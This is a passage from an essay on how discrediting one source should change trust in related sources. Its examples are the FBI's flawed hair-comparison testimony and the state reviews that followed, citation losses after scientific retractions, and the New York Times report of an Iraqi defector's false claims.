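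The second step is difficult because hairs from one head vary, hairs from different people can look the same, and nobody knows how many people share a given set of features. An examiner could therefore properly testify that the defendant was not the source of a hair, or that he was one of an unknown number of people who could be, but not that the hair was his or how likely that was. The researcher Barry Gaudette took this position in 1976, and by 1985 senior FBI staff accepted that hair could not uniquely identify a person.

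But "could be" covers everything from almost certain to very unlikely, and jurors want to know which. According to a Department of Justice background paper, Gaudette made 370,230 comparisons between head hairs and found only nine pairs he couldn't tell apart, or about 1 in 41,000. That figure is the share of pairs from different people that looked alike in one study, whose methods critics have questioned. Some witnesses used a figure like this as if it were the chance that a matching hair came from someone other than the defendant, but that chance also depends on how many other people might have left the hair.

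DNA testing gives a better idea of how often matches are wrong. A bibliography from NIST, the US standards agency, summarises a 2002 study of hairs that the FBI laboratory received between 1996 and 2000. Examiners had matched 80 hairs to specific people under the microscope, and DNA testing ruled out the matched person for nine of them. So a match was some evidence, but about one in nine was false, even though the police presumably had other reasons to suspect many of these people.

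### The review of FBI testimony

The review began after the exoneration of three men whose trials had included flawed testimony from three different FBI examiners. The FBI and the Justice Department carried it out with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The first results appear in their joint release, *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (Innocence Project, 2015).

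The reviewers looked for cases in which an examiner had linked a defendant to a crime. They limited the search to cases from before 2000, when DNA testing of hairs became routine at the FBI. They identified nearly 3,000 possible cases and had reviewed about 500 by March 2015. Most of those reviewed were trials, for which they read the transcript of the examiner's testimony. When the defendant had pleaded guilty, they had only the laboratory report.

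The reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials in which the examiner's testimony had helped to incriminate the defendant. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the cases ended in death sentences, and 33 of those contained errors. By the time of the release, nine of these defendants had been executed and five had died of other causes on death row.

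Cole and colleagues set out the three kinds of statement that counted as errors:

- The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from one person and nobody else.
- The examiner gave a probability, or called a false match rare, in a way that suggested valid statistics.
- The examiner used the number of hairs he had examined in his career to make the match seem more certain.

Michael Malone of the FBI made the last kind of error in a 1990 kidnapping trial. He testified that in 10,000 comparisons he had only twice been unable to tell apart hairs from two different people. But in real cases Malone did not know whose hairs he was looking at, so he could not count his mistakes.

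The 96% is the share of transcripts in which an examiner claimed more than the science allowed. Cole and colleagues point out that this figure is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 100% of the matched hairs having come from somebody else. The review undercut the testimony but did not show that any defendant was innocent.

The reviewers were also strict, counting a transcript as faulty if it contained one erroneous statement, even if the examiner had said elsewhere that hair comparison could not identify anyone. But by 2018 the FBI had found more than 2,000 errors in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%), or four or five per faulty transcript, so strictness doesn't explain much of the result. A more serious weakness is that the FBI has never published the transcripts or even the names of the cases, so nobody outside the FBI can check its judgements.

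### What the FBI taught state examiners

According to the joint release, the FBI's two-week courses reached "several hundred" state and local examiners over 25 years. The Independent's *FBI Lab's woes cast a growing shadow* puts the number at 600 to 1,000, and Cole and colleagues mention claims that there were thousands, from 48 states. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, describes a one-week course that supplemented the training examiners received from their own laboratories. The FBI's *Introduction to Hair Examination*, a course description captured in 2009, also describes a one-week course, with some discussion of "court testimony issues".

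The release admits that the courses included "some of the same scientifically flawed language" that FBI examiners used in court. Cole and colleagues mention notes that seem to confirm this, from a student named Joyce Gilchrist, a forensic scientist who was later disgraced. The notes suggest that the FBI taught her to get around the method's limits by telling jurors how rarely she had seen matching hairs from different people.

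The teachers may not have known any better. Two former heads of the FBI's hair unit said in hindsight that they had not been properly trained to answer the jurors' obvious question, how often different people's hairs seem to match. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the FBI's hair examiners had no written standards for explaining their results in court until 2012. Without such standards, students would probably have learned to testify by copying their teachers.

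Still, a week or two of training is short, and some students must have ignored what they heard. Before it reviewed any cases, the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that investigates crime laboratories, wrote that the FBI's errors did "not necessarily mean" that Texas analysts had made similar ones, according to Voice Media Group. The commission also thought it was unclear whether the FBI had taught principles that led to overstatement, or whether its students had followed them.

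### What the state reviews found

The FBI's review did not cover state and local examiners. In April 2013 the main accrediting body for American crime laboratories encouraged, but did not require, its members to review their own hair cases. The FBI later urged the states to review examiners it had trained. In 2023, Cole and colleagues knew of some form of review in 17 states, including Texas, New York and Pennsylvania. None had published its results by then, and only Texas gave the researchers its data.

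Texas was also the first state to start a review. The commission voted unanimously for it in January 2014 (Smith, 2014, *Hair Analysis*). The commission began with 813 cases, of which 360 involved a meaningful match and a conviction. It thought a transcript might exist for only 79 of those, and could eventually judge the testimony in 58.

Cole and colleagues added cases from their registry of people whom courts convicted and later cleared. They applied the FBI's definitions of error as closely as they could.

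| Whose testimony, and in which cases | Cases | Cases with errors |
|---|---|---|
| FBI examiners, trials reviewed by 2018 | 484 | 450 (93%) |
| FBI examiners, cases that ended in exoneration | 19 | 16 (84%) |
| Texas state and local examiners, trials | 58 | 25 (43%) |
| Other examiners, mostly state and local, cases that ended in exoneration | 99 | 39 (39%) |

The Texas figure for state examiners is more trustworthy than Cole and colleagues' figure because the Texas commission had trial transcripts. Cole and colleagues had no complete transcript for about 70% of their cases and must have missed some errors. But transcripts were missing for their FBI cases too, and they still found errors in 84% of those, so missing transcripts probably don't explain the whole difference.

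State examiners overstated their evidence about half as often as the FBI examiners who had taught many of them. The ranking that put the FBI first was an estimate based on reputation, and on this measure it was wrong. But anyone who had assumed that state examiners stayed within the science should have lost a lot of trust in them, because roughly four in ten overstated their evidence.

None of this shows how much the FBI's courses contributed to the errors. Cole and colleagues could confirm in only 15 of the 99 cases that the FBI had trained the examiner, so they could not compare trained examiners with untrained ones. Training also isn't the only possible cause, because when the FBI checked 1,729 of its own examiners' written reports, it found errors in about half, a far lower rate than in their testimony.

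Myron Scholberg, a former head of the FBI's hair unit, wrote in one report that a hair was like the victim's and "could have originated from her", but he testified at the trial that it had "a unique pattern". Cole and colleagues think that examiners exaggerated in court mostly to help win the case, although they also mention that testimony is longer than a report and that the reports may come from different cases. If they are right about the motive, an examiner with no connection to the FBI might have exaggerated for the same reason.

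### A bad habit and a weak method

The review found errors in 257 of 268 trials, which is hard to explain unless the examiners had learned to testify that way. It also found errors by 26 of the 28 examiners. That would be a strange coincidence if each had simply been careless, but it isn't conclusive on its own, because a single bad statement was enough to put an examiner among the 26. One careless FBI examiner's mistakes would be very weak evidence about a state examiner in Texas, but the review was close to a direct finding about the training they shared. In the earlier calculation with two economists, a direct finding about their school did the most damage to the credibility of its other graduates.

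The case of Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, was different. She pleaded guilty in 2013 to tampering with evidence and other crimes. She had reported results for samples she never tested and had contaminated others so that they would test positive. The tests themselves were good, and nobody had taught her to skip them, so a colleague who ran them properly on an untouched sample would have got the right answer.

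Dookhan's fraud did cast some doubt on her colleagues, but for other reasons. If she had contaminated a sample before a colleague tested it, his honest result would be wrong too. Her managers also accepted for years that she reported far more results than anyone else in the laboratory, so they might have missed a second cheat. It would have been sensible to audit her colleagues' work, but there was much less reason to expect the same misconduct than there was when the Texas commission began reviewing its transcripts.

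Individual hair examiners have also committed misconduct. In a 1988 case in Cleveland, Joseph Serowik reported that a hair was consistent with the defendant's in every characteristic he had considered, but his notes recorded differences in root, length and perhaps colour. This is a reason to check Serowik's other cases and to ask who was supervising him, but it is hardly any evidence about an examiner in Virginia.

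Overstatement is also easier to correct than fabrication. If an examiner compared hairs competently but testified that they "matched", a later reader can replace his claim with "could have come from the defendant" and see what remains of the case. The reader can't do this with a result that a chemist invented, because there is no weaker true claim to substitute.

But the corrected claim may be very weak evidence, whoever makes it. In 60 of the 99 exoneration cases from outside the FBI, the examiner had said nothing that the reviewers would call an error. In 1985, for example, a Wisconsin jury convicted Steven Avery of a rape he did not commit. The examiner at his trial had said only that a hair on his shirt was consistent with the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with each other, and that she could not give a probability.

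Cole and colleagues found that, among defendants whom courts later cleared, examiners had called the hairs consistent in 117 cases and excluded the defendant in only 49. These figures overstate how often the method fails, because many innocent people whom an examiner excluded would never have stood trial. But they suggest that the method separates the guilty from the innocent rather poorly. That weakness affects every examiner who uses a microscope alone, so it is a reason to doubt even careful examiners who never took an FBI course.

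### Reasons to investigate and reasons to disbelieve

A prosecutor might object that an examiner's testimony should be judged on its own transcript. The Texas figures give this objection considerable support. If the commission had extended *falsus in uno* from one witness to an entire profession and disbelieved every state examiner once the FBI admitted error, it would have been wrong about the testimony in 33 of the 58 trials.

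But a transcript can't count for or against an examiner until someone reads it. If the Texas Forensic Science Commission had waited for evidence against a particular examiner, it might never have found the 25 trials that did contain errors, because defence lawyers and judges had already heard that testimony and mostly not noticed the problem. Texas knew where to look because the FBI had admitted its own errors. Commissioner Arthur Eisenberg said in a statement quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center, "We have a moral responsibility to find out". The commission also has the legal power to investigate without a complaint, and it gives the hair review as its example.

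A finding about one source justifies an inquiry into another if it makes a problem likely enough to be worth checking for. It justifies disbelief only if the second source's report no longer adequately supports the claim, given everything else the hearer knows. The threshold for inquiry is usually much lower. Reading a transcript takes a few hours, and failing to read it might leave an innocent person in prison, so even a 5% chance of a serious error would probably be enough reason to read it, but not to throw out the testimony.

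The two thresholds are closer together when checking is impossible. In 281 of the 360 Texas cases with a meaningful match and a conviction, the commission did not expect to find a transcript. If the hair still exists, a DNA test is better than a transcript anyway, because it addresses whose hair it was and not just how the examiner described it. If neither survives, a judge can rely only on the general record of state examiners. She should then probably assume the match showed only that the hair could have come from the person it was matched to, and ask whether the other evidence would have been enough.

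### How courts have responded

The most important ruling on state examiners comes from Pennsylvania, which tried David Chmiel in 2002 for murdering three elderly siblings and sentenced him to death. George Surma, a state police examiner, had compared six hairs from a mask made from a sweater sleeve. He testified that two were "microscopically similar" to Chmiel's hair but not to his brother's or the victims'.

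After the 2015 release, Chmiel asked for a new hearing. He was years past the deadline, so he needed a fact that nobody could have discovered earlier with reasonable effort. Prosecutors replied that people had known about the problems with hair comparison at the time of his trial. In November 2017 the state's Supreme Court sided with Chmiel. According to Criminal Legal News, the court reasoned that earlier criticism was different from a public admission by the FBI that nearly all hair comparison testimony by its own examiners was wrong. The summary in Justia's *Pennsylvania v. Chmiel (majority)* also mentions the FBI's admission that it had taught state examiners. The court ruled only that Chmiel could argue that Surma's testimony was wrong.

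The judges disagreed about how widely the FBI's admission applied. Chief Justice Saylor (2017), in *Commonwealth v. Chmiel*, agreed that the court could hear the case, but doubted that Surma had linked Chmiel to the crime in the way the FBI had repudiated. His doubt is reasonable, since "microscopically similar" is close to what an examiner may properly say. Justice Mundy dissented, and explained in a later case, *Edmiston* (available on FindLaw), that the FBI had played no direct part in Chmiel's case and that Chmiel had produced no evidence that it had trained Surma.

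Chmiel's lawyers had asked for disclosure of whether Surma had taken an FBI course, as Justice Donohue (2017) pointed out in a separate opinion criticising the "dubious strategy" of the state's Attorney General. Mundy's objection would be a good reason to deny Chmiel a new trial. It is a weaker reason to refuse him a hearing, because the prosecution was in a much better position than Chmiel, who was on death row, to know where a police examiner had trained.

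The ruling soon affected other prisoners. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2018) records that in April 2018 the Supreme Court ordered a lower court to reconsider another hair case in light of it. Mundy accepted that Edmiston's petition was also on time under *Chmiel*. But a prisoner who wins the right to be heard can still wait years for an outcome. Chmiel's own case was back before the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2020) five years after the FBI's release.

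Federal prisoners could bring claims more easily, because the Justice Department promised not to object that the claims were late. The Forensics Forum's *Federal court in Pennsylvania allows the re-sentencing of a man* (2016) describes an uncontested motion by a defendant who had pleaded guilty because of an invalid hair report. But most FBI examiners had testified in state courts, where the promise did not apply.

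Even a direct finding against the FBI's own examiner has not always been enough to win relief. In 2022 the Arkansas Supreme Court refused relief to Lonnie Strawhacker, although the FBI had repudiated testimony that Malone gave at Strawhacker's trial. Courts in such cases also ask whether the verdict would probably have been different without the bad evidence, and Justice Wynne, dissenting, thought it would have been. The state had flown Malone in from Washington and told the jury that his testimony was the "fatal blow". According to Wynne, the state was so confident in the hair comparison that it never tested the fingerprints, blood or saliva.

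## Retracted papers, co-authors and neighbouring research

When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists have to decide which other papers to doubt, much as Texas had to decide what the FBI's admission meant for its own examiners. Scientists' citations provide a detailed record of these decisions, which economists have used to measure how far doubt spreads.

The discredit from a retraction sometimes spreads too far. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal *Science* retracted the paper within a year, and investigators later found fraud. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) describe how South Korea then cut its funding for stem cell research for five years, some scientists elsewhere left the field, and hardly anyone examined Hwang's lesser claims for two years. In late 2007 researchers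 at Harvard showed that some of those claims had been useful.

### What a retraction is and how to measure its effects

A correction repairs part of a paper, while a retraction withdraws all of it. Either the authors or the journal's editors can retract a paper, and the editors sometimes do so at the request of the authors' employer. Some retraction notices explain the problem in detail, and others are one sentence long. Of the 1,104 retracted biomedical papers that Azoulay and colleagues studied, about a third contained faked data and a quarter contained honest errors. Plagiarism, duplicate publication and results that nobody could replicate each accounted for about 8%.

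Citations are an imperfect measure of trust. A scientist may believe a paper but stop citing it because she has moved to another subject. She may also leave it out to make her own work look more original, which is easier to get away with if the paper is close to a retracted one. A 10% fall in citations could mean either that each reader trusts the paper 10% less, or that one reader in ten has abandoned it and the other nine never heard about the retraction.

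Citations also fall as papers age, so researchers need a comparison group to isolate the effect of a retraction. Azoulay and colleagues used the papers printed immediately before and after each affected paper in the same issue of the same journal. Suppose an affected paper had 10 citations a year before a retraction and 8 afterwards, while the comparison papers went from 10 to 8.5. Ageing explains most of the fall, and the retraction accounts for the difference between 8.5 and 8, or about 6%. This method works only if citations to both groups followed the same trend before the retractions, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of a difference.

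### Papers by other people on the same subject

Azoulay and colleagues found related papers with an algorithm from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, that compares the subject keywords professional indexers assign to each paper. They kept only papers that were published before the retraction and shared no author with the retracted paper. That left about 60,000 related papers and 110,000 controls.

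The related papers lost 5.7% of their yearly citations relative to the controls, and the retracted papers lost 69%. The losses depended on whether the retracted results could still be true.

| State of the retracted results | Change in citations to the retracted paper | Change in citations to related papers |
|---|---|---|
| Still valid (e.g. the publisher printed the paper twice) | −38% | +4%, too small to distinguish from zero |
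| In doubt (e.g. others could not replicate them) | −66% | −8.7% |
| Invalid (e.g. faked data) | −73% | −6.2% |

Scientists don't avoid a subject merely because a journal has retracted a paper about it. Plagiarism reflects badly on the plagiarist but gives no reason to doubt the paper's results, and readers seem to have understood this.

Azoulay and colleagues also found that citations fell by 14.8% for related papers that had cited the retracted paper, and so might have relied on it, but rose by 6.1% for those it had cited. These older papers could not have depended on the faulty results, and they suggest that scientists who stayed in the field went back to them. This resembles the café owner becoming the best source on the quay once the clerk is discredited, although a paper can attract more citations without anyone trusting it more.

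The response to fraud is harder to justify. Among retracted papers with invalid results, fraud reduced citations to related papers by 7.8%, while honest mistakes had no effect on average, even though the retracted results were equally worthless in both cases. Readers might reasonably think that mistakes are isolated and that fraud suggests more fraud in related work. Some mistakes certainly are isolated. One team retracted a paper on dragonfly genes after discovering that it had analysed a butterfly, which is no reason to doubt other teams' research on dragonflies.

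Some honest mistakes are likely to recur across a whole field. If a supplier's cell line is contaminated, every laboratory that uses it may get wrong results. By contrast, a scientist who invents his data does not affect the data of a competitor he has never met. Readers who react to dishonesty and ignore honest error will therefore sometimes doubt the wrong papers.

### Lost trust and lost interest

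Even the 5.7% drop in citations may not reflect doubt about the related papers. After a retraction, fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell even more sharply. When fewer people write about a subject, its older papers will lose citations even if everyone still believes them.

Scientists can have good reasons for leaving a line of research after a fraud. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, faked spectacular results about transistors made from organic materials, and later work suggested that the effect he reported was impossible in the materials he had used. People who left that research did so because they had learned it was unpromising, not because they had judged the remaining papers inaccurate. In Hwang's case, scientists seem to have left partly to avoid the association, and so missed something useful.

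Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these motives by comparing academic scientists with scientists at companies. They reasoned that companies care less about a field's reputation and more about whether it might lead to a product. Both groups cut their citations to retracted papers by about the same amount. Academics also cut their citations to related papers, but company scientists hardly did.

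This is fairly good evidence that something other than doubt was involved, since a company that builds a drug on a false result stands to lose a lot of money. It isn't conclusive, because company scientists may do more applied work. Azoulay and colleagues also found that academics hardly penalised related papers either if a patent had cited them. They conclude that concern for reputation plays an important part but say they can't measure how large it is.

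A better measure of trust would divide a paper's citations by the number of new papers in its field. If citations fell but the ratio stayed the same, the field would have shrunk without its researchers losing trust in older papers. A fall in the ratio would be stronger evidence of doubt. Replicating a sample of the related papers would be better still, since it would show whether the doubt was deserved.

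### The same author's earlier papers

In 1987 the NIH censured Charles Glueck, a leading cholesterol researcher, for serious misconduct in a study of children. Other scientists had cited his 200 papers more than 10,000 times. Should they have trusted his other 199 papers less after the censure?

In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) studied 376 American medical school researchers who had a paper retracted, and compared them with 759 who had published in the same journal issues. They left out retractions where the results remained valid. They also removed each author's papers on the same narrow subject as the retracted one, so that a shrinking field would not distort the comparison. Citations to the remaining earlier papers fell by 10.7%.

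This is the scientific version of *falsus in uno*, in a moderate form. Readers extended some doubt to an author's unrelated work but didn't discard it. They also distinguished honesty from competence, or at least behaved as if they did, because the fall was 8.2% after a mistake and 17.6% after misconduct. (The difference between those two figures only just passes a lenient statistical test.)

The results by eminence are more surprising. Azoulay and colleagues defined eminent authors as those in the top quarter, first by citations and then by NIH funding.

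| Author's standing before the retraction | Fall after a mistake | Fall after misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter by citations | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Everyone else | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Top quarter by funding | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Everyone else | 12.6% | 14.1% |

Eminence did not protect scientists after misconduct, and may have made their losses worse. Azoulay and colleagues admit that the evidence for larger losses is weak. When eminence is measured by funding, the gap between eminent and less eminent scientists is only four percentage points.

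They explain the pattern with a simple model. Write p for the probability that a scientist is reliable, and α for how many times more often unreliable scientists have such a retraction than reliable ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a retraction is:

P(reliable, given a retraction) = p / [p + (1 − p)α]

Suppose an eminent scientist has p = 0.9 and a less eminent one has p = 0.5. If retractions for honest mistakes are only weak evidence, with α = 2, the eminent scientist falls to 0.82 and the other to 0.33. If misconduct is strong evidence, with α = 25, they fall to 0.26 and 0.04. The less eminent scientist loses more in the first case (0.17 against 0.08), but the eminent one loses more in the second (0.64 against 0.46) because a higher starting probability can fall further.

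If eminence signals reliability and misconduct signals unreliability, a smaller share of eminent scientists' retractions should be for misconduct. In the sample, the share was 38% for eminent authors and 42% for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues call this small difference an anomaly and suggest that readers may be overreacting to misconduct by famous people. But the sample had only 110 eminent authors, so the true difference could easily be ten percentage points or more, and the anomaly may not exist.

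They offer two other explanations. More people hear about fraud by a famous scientist, so more people stop citing him, even if each reacts just as they would to anyone else. Some readers may also withhold citations as punishment. *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct*, a post on a research blog, summarises a study that makes the second explanation more plausible. The study followed 210 scientists at American research universities who had faced public allegations of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. Other scientists cited their earlier papers less afterwards, and their closest colleagues cut back the most. Such an allegation gives little reason to doubt a scientist's measurements, so most of the loss must have another cause.

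### Earlier collaborators

In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens studied former collaborators of scientists found guilty of misconduct. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded medical research, had made these findings between 1993 and 2008. The collaborators had worked with the scientists earlier and had no connection to the misconduct, but they lost 8–9% of their citations compared with a control group.

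That is about half of what authors lost after a retraction for misconduct in *The Career Effects of Scandal*. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and most authors in that study were not clearly to blame either. But the loss still seems large for people the investigators had not accused of anything.

Whether it is unreasonable to stop citing related papers depends on which papers they are. If the guilty scientist supplied data for a joint paper, that paper is suspect, however honest the co-authors were. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel gave fraudulent data to his doctoral students, and many of their dissertations needed reassessing as a result. Working in the same laboratory is a weaker link, but it justifies doubt if the laboratory's habits caused the problem, for example if nobody ever looked at anyone else's raw data. If a collaborator used her own data and the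 guilty scientist had no part in the paper, the two are linked only by having once worked together.

Hussinger and Pellens think this last link explains the loss. They compare it with Hollywood during the Red Scare, when actors who had merely worked with someone who was later blacklisted got fewer roles. Like those actors, who could not have known whom the studios would blacklist, a scientist usually can't know that a colleague will turn out to be a cheat.

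Hussinger and Pellens nevertheless regard the reaction as rational in a sense, because nobody has time to check every result and scientists have to rely on reputation. This argument is less convincing given that the Office of Research Integrity publishes the names of the guilty and the details of each case, so readers can often find out whether a collaborator was involved. Hussinger and Pellens also point out that a scientist who suspects a colleague has less reason to report him if she expects to share the penalty.

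### Junior authors of eminent scientists' retracted papers

The study closest to the question about ranked sources is *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi. The title refers to sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", the tendency of already famous scientists to receive more of the credit. Jin and her colleagues asked who receives the blame. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the study compared co-authors of the same retracted paper, using other scientists with similar publication records as controls. It excluded self-reported errors, and an earlier version also excluded cases where several papers were retracted at once.

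Senior authors were mostly unharmed, but their junior co-authors often lost heavily, and some saw their careers end. This is compatible with the finding that eminence offers no protection, because that finding came from comparing established scientists on different papers. Jin and her colleagues also excluded the worst scandals, which left them with weaker evidence against each author, and a strong reputation can withstand weaker evidence.

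The junior authors' losses only appear to support the principle that discrediting a trusted source should lower trust in a less trusted one. Under that principle, the junior author should lose credibility because the senior author has. But the retraction discredited a paper by both authors, and the senior author lost very little credibility, which may be exactly why the junior author lost so much.

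Suppose readers think a senior author's errors would ruin 1 paper in 100 and a junior author's 5 in 100. A journal then retracts a paper they wrote together because one of them made an error. The odds are about five to one that the junior author made it, a probability of roughly 83%. If both authors had been junior scientists with the same record, the probability would have been 50% for each. Readers are therefore right to suspect the junior author more because the senior author has a good reputation.

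The same reasoning gives the opposite result if an inquiry finds that the senior author was responsible. The junior author's fault is no longer needed to explain the error, so the probability that he spoiled the paper returns to about 5%. In this case, discrediting the more reliable source should raise trust in the less reliable one. The usual exceptions apply, such as when the junior author helped to hide the fraud, learned his methods from the person who committed it, or used the same data.

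The junior author's heavier loss could have explanations other than an inference about who erred. In the model with p and α, he loses more even if readers treat the retraction as equally strong evidence against both authors, because they knew less about him beforehand. Readers may also assume that the junior author is at fault, whatever the evidence. Or people may forget his earlier work. *Retractions* reports that first authors, who are often students or recent graduates, were less likely than last authors to publish in the field again. A scientist who has left research no longer gives talks or writes papers that remind people of his earlier ones, so those may lose citations.

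Evidence about who was blamed gives some support to the first explanation. When notices or investigations singled out an author, it was usually a student, a recent graduate or a technician. These people also do most of the experiments, so they have more opportunities to make errors and to fake results. But official blame may be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues mention a *New York Times* report about a prominent cancer researcher who faced accusations of fraud and largely blamed junior researchers and collaborators elsewhere. If senior scientists can shift the blame, a record of who received it will make junior scientists look less reliable than they are.

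Several comparisons would help to separate these explanations:

- Some journals print a statement of who did what. If readers are working out who erred, a junior author who only ran the statistics should lose little when the faked part was an image.
- If a weaker record is the reason, junior authors with unusually strong records should lose no more than senior authors with similar ones. A remaining gap would point to rank itself.
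- When an inquiry clears a junior author, sound reasoning requires readers to restore most of their trust in him. If his citations stay down while he continues to publish, that would suggest unfair blame.

The most direct test would be to replicate the junior authors' earlier papers alongside those of the controls. If the junior authors' papers held up equally well, readers would have been wrong to abandon them. Repeating the citation studies on recent cases would also help. The retractions in both of Azoulay's samples date from 2009 or earlier, when journals retracted only about one paper in 10,000. Retractions have become much more common since, and readers may now treat a single one as weaker evidence about the paper's authors, or may no longer notice it.

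## Leading news outlets and less careful ones

Scientists who stop trusting a paper usually keep reading the journal that published it, but a reader who stops trusting a newspaper can leave for a completely different kind of outlet. People disagree about whether she should. Some say that because the respected newspaper got something important wrong, she should try the outlets it looks down on. Others say that if even a newspaper with editors and fact-checkers can fail, an outlet without them must be worse. The second view is the principle about the clerk and the café owner, applied to the press.

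### A defector's story in the New York Times

Before the invasion of Iraq, the *New York Times* reported the claims of Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, an Iraqi defector. He said he had helped renovate secret facilities for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in underground wells, in private villas and under a Baghdad hospital. Government experts told the paper that his information seemed reliable and significant.

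The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the story in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying* and describes an article about it from five years later. That article suggested that al-Haideri had lied, either to get an American visa or because the exile politician Ahmed Chalabi had persuaded him to. It also suggested that American intelligence officials had at least suspected this.

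Suppose two readers learn all this. Nora decides to get her news from an alternative website instead of the *Times*. Tom, who has always trusted the website less than the *Times*, decides to trust it even less.

Tom's reasoning works if he has ranked the two outlets on the quality in which the *Times* fell short. Alexander thinks the *Times* could have asked whether the government had a reason to lie and whether other defectors told the same story. If the website publishes similar stories and makes fewer of these checks, it would probably miss any false story that the *Times* missed. But an editor who never believed the Pentagon might have rejected the story without checking anything.

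An overall ranking hides this difference. Suppose one story in ten relies on intelligence that officials have endorsed, and the rest are ordinary news. Tom thinks the *Times* gets 95% of ordinary stories and 80% of intelligence stories right, while the website gets 70% and 60% right. After reading about al-Haideri, he lowers the *Times* to 50% on intelligence stories. Nothing he has learned lowers either of the website's figures, so he now rates it above the *Times* on intelligence. But the overall accuracy of the *Times* falls only from 93.5% to 90.5%, still far above the website's 69%.

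Nora's reasoning is stronger if the *Times* erred because of bias. If it believed al-Haideri because it deferred too much to officials who wanted a war, an outlet that doesn't defer to them would be less likely to make that mistake. But the website's lack of this one fault is not a reason to trust it, even if it rejected al-Haideri's story at the time.

Suppose Nora thinks the website is equally likely to be careful or contrarian. A careful website would reject 80% of false official claims and 10% of true ones, while a contrarian one would reject every official claim. Learning that the website rejected a false claim lowers the probability that it is careful from 50% to 44%, because a contrarian website was more likely to reject it. She learns much more from how it treated official claims that turned out to be true. If it also rejected one of those, the probability would fall to about 7%,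 and if it accepted one, she would know it isn't contrarian.

If Nora had trusted the website less because it contradicted the *Times*, discrediting the *Times* restores that lost trust, as with the two witnesses who disagreed about the ferry. She has no reason to trust the website more than she did before the contradiction.

### Bounded distrust

Alexander recommends an attitude towards news outlets that he calls "bounded distrust". A liberal who distrusts Fox News should still believe it when it shows live pictures of a shooting at a baseball stadium, because inventing a shooting would go far beyond anything Fox has done. An outlet can be unreliable about some kinds of statement and dependable about others, so a discrediting finding should reduce trust only in the kind of statement it concerns.

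In his post about media lying, Alexander argues that outlets from the *Times* to Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy website, rarely make up facts and instead mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out the context. When Infowars claimed that nobody had died in the Sandy Hook school shooting, it cited a real FBI report that listed no murders in the town that year. The murders were missing because the report relied on figures from local police, and state police had investigated the shooting. Likewise, the *Times* correctly reported what al-Haideri said and what officials thought of him.

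So his lie gives Nora good reason to doubt the next story in which officials vouch for a defector, whether it appears in the *Times* or in any other newspaper that takes their word for it. It gives her no reason to doubt the quotations or election results in the *Times*.

Alexander is probably too generous to Infowars. It lost a $965 million defamation case over its claims that the Sandy Hook shooting was a hoax and that the bereaved parents were actors. Those are false statements of fact, and readers are no better off if someone else made them up first. An outlet can publish almost any falsehood by finding a person who will say it.

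The limits an outlet keeps to can also change. An outlet that has never faked an event might do so once if enough depended on it, and outlets can let their standards slip without announcing it. A reader who worked out a paper's habits twenty years ago may be relying on outdated knowledge.

### When distrust has to keep growing

If Nora thinks the *Times* knowingly helped officials deceive the public, she has to explain why other papers didn't expose it, and she may come to distrust them too. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) argued that this kind of growing distrust distinguishes the conspiracy theories we should not believe from others.

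Keeley accepted that some conspiracies, such as Watergate, are real. He also rejected the usual complaint that conspiracy theories are impossible to falsify. Unlike the rocks and planets that scientists study, Richard Nixon tried to mislead his investigators, so anyone who gave up at the first contrary evidence would have missed what he was doing. The problem arises when no convincing evidence appears over time and the believer has to distrust more and more people to explain why. This undermines other beliefs too, because we depend on other people's word even to know that the platypus is a mammal and gold is an element. Keeley's extreme example is Holocaust denial. A conspiracy able to fake that much evidence could have faked the whole Second World War, so the denier has little reason left to believe anything about the period.

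Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some officials are hiding a crime. An inquiry would clear them 95% of the time if they were innocent and 30% of the time if they were guilty, because investigators can miss things or take bribes. If three independent inquiries clear them, the probability of a crime falls to about 3%. To keep it at 50%, she has to believe that an inquiry would clear guilty officials 95% of the time too. But then she also can't rely on those investigators when they clear someone she likes.

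1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) gives a good reply to Keeley, that only theories about conspiracies with pervasive influence on public institutions require such wide distrust. Al-Haideri, for example, could have deceived the *Times* with very little help. It also matters whether the institutions are independent. If the three inquiries all relied on the same police file, they count as one, and the probability of a crime falls only to 24%. The foreign services that believed Curveball had apparently relied on the same debriefings, so a sceptic needed to doubt only those.

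The run-up to the Iraq war also shows that Keeley's test takes time to work. In early 2003, a reader who doubted the claims about mobile weapons laboratories had to disagree with the CIA and the Secretary of State. By March 2005, the Iraq Survey Group and two official inquiries largely agreed with her, so her doubts required much less distrust. The test supports her doubts in 2005, but applying it in 2003 might have led her to drop them.

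### Doing one's own research

Instead of choosing between outlets, Nora could look into Iraq's weapons herself. In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) argues that laypeople who do this usually end up further from the truth, because they can't judge the evidence. Expertise is so narrow that a specialist in Renaissance farming may be unable to assess claims about Renaissance intellectual life. He allows "shallow research", his term for consulting mainstream books and media to find out which experts to believe. He even claims that we should expect self-reliance to do no better than an unreliable authority.

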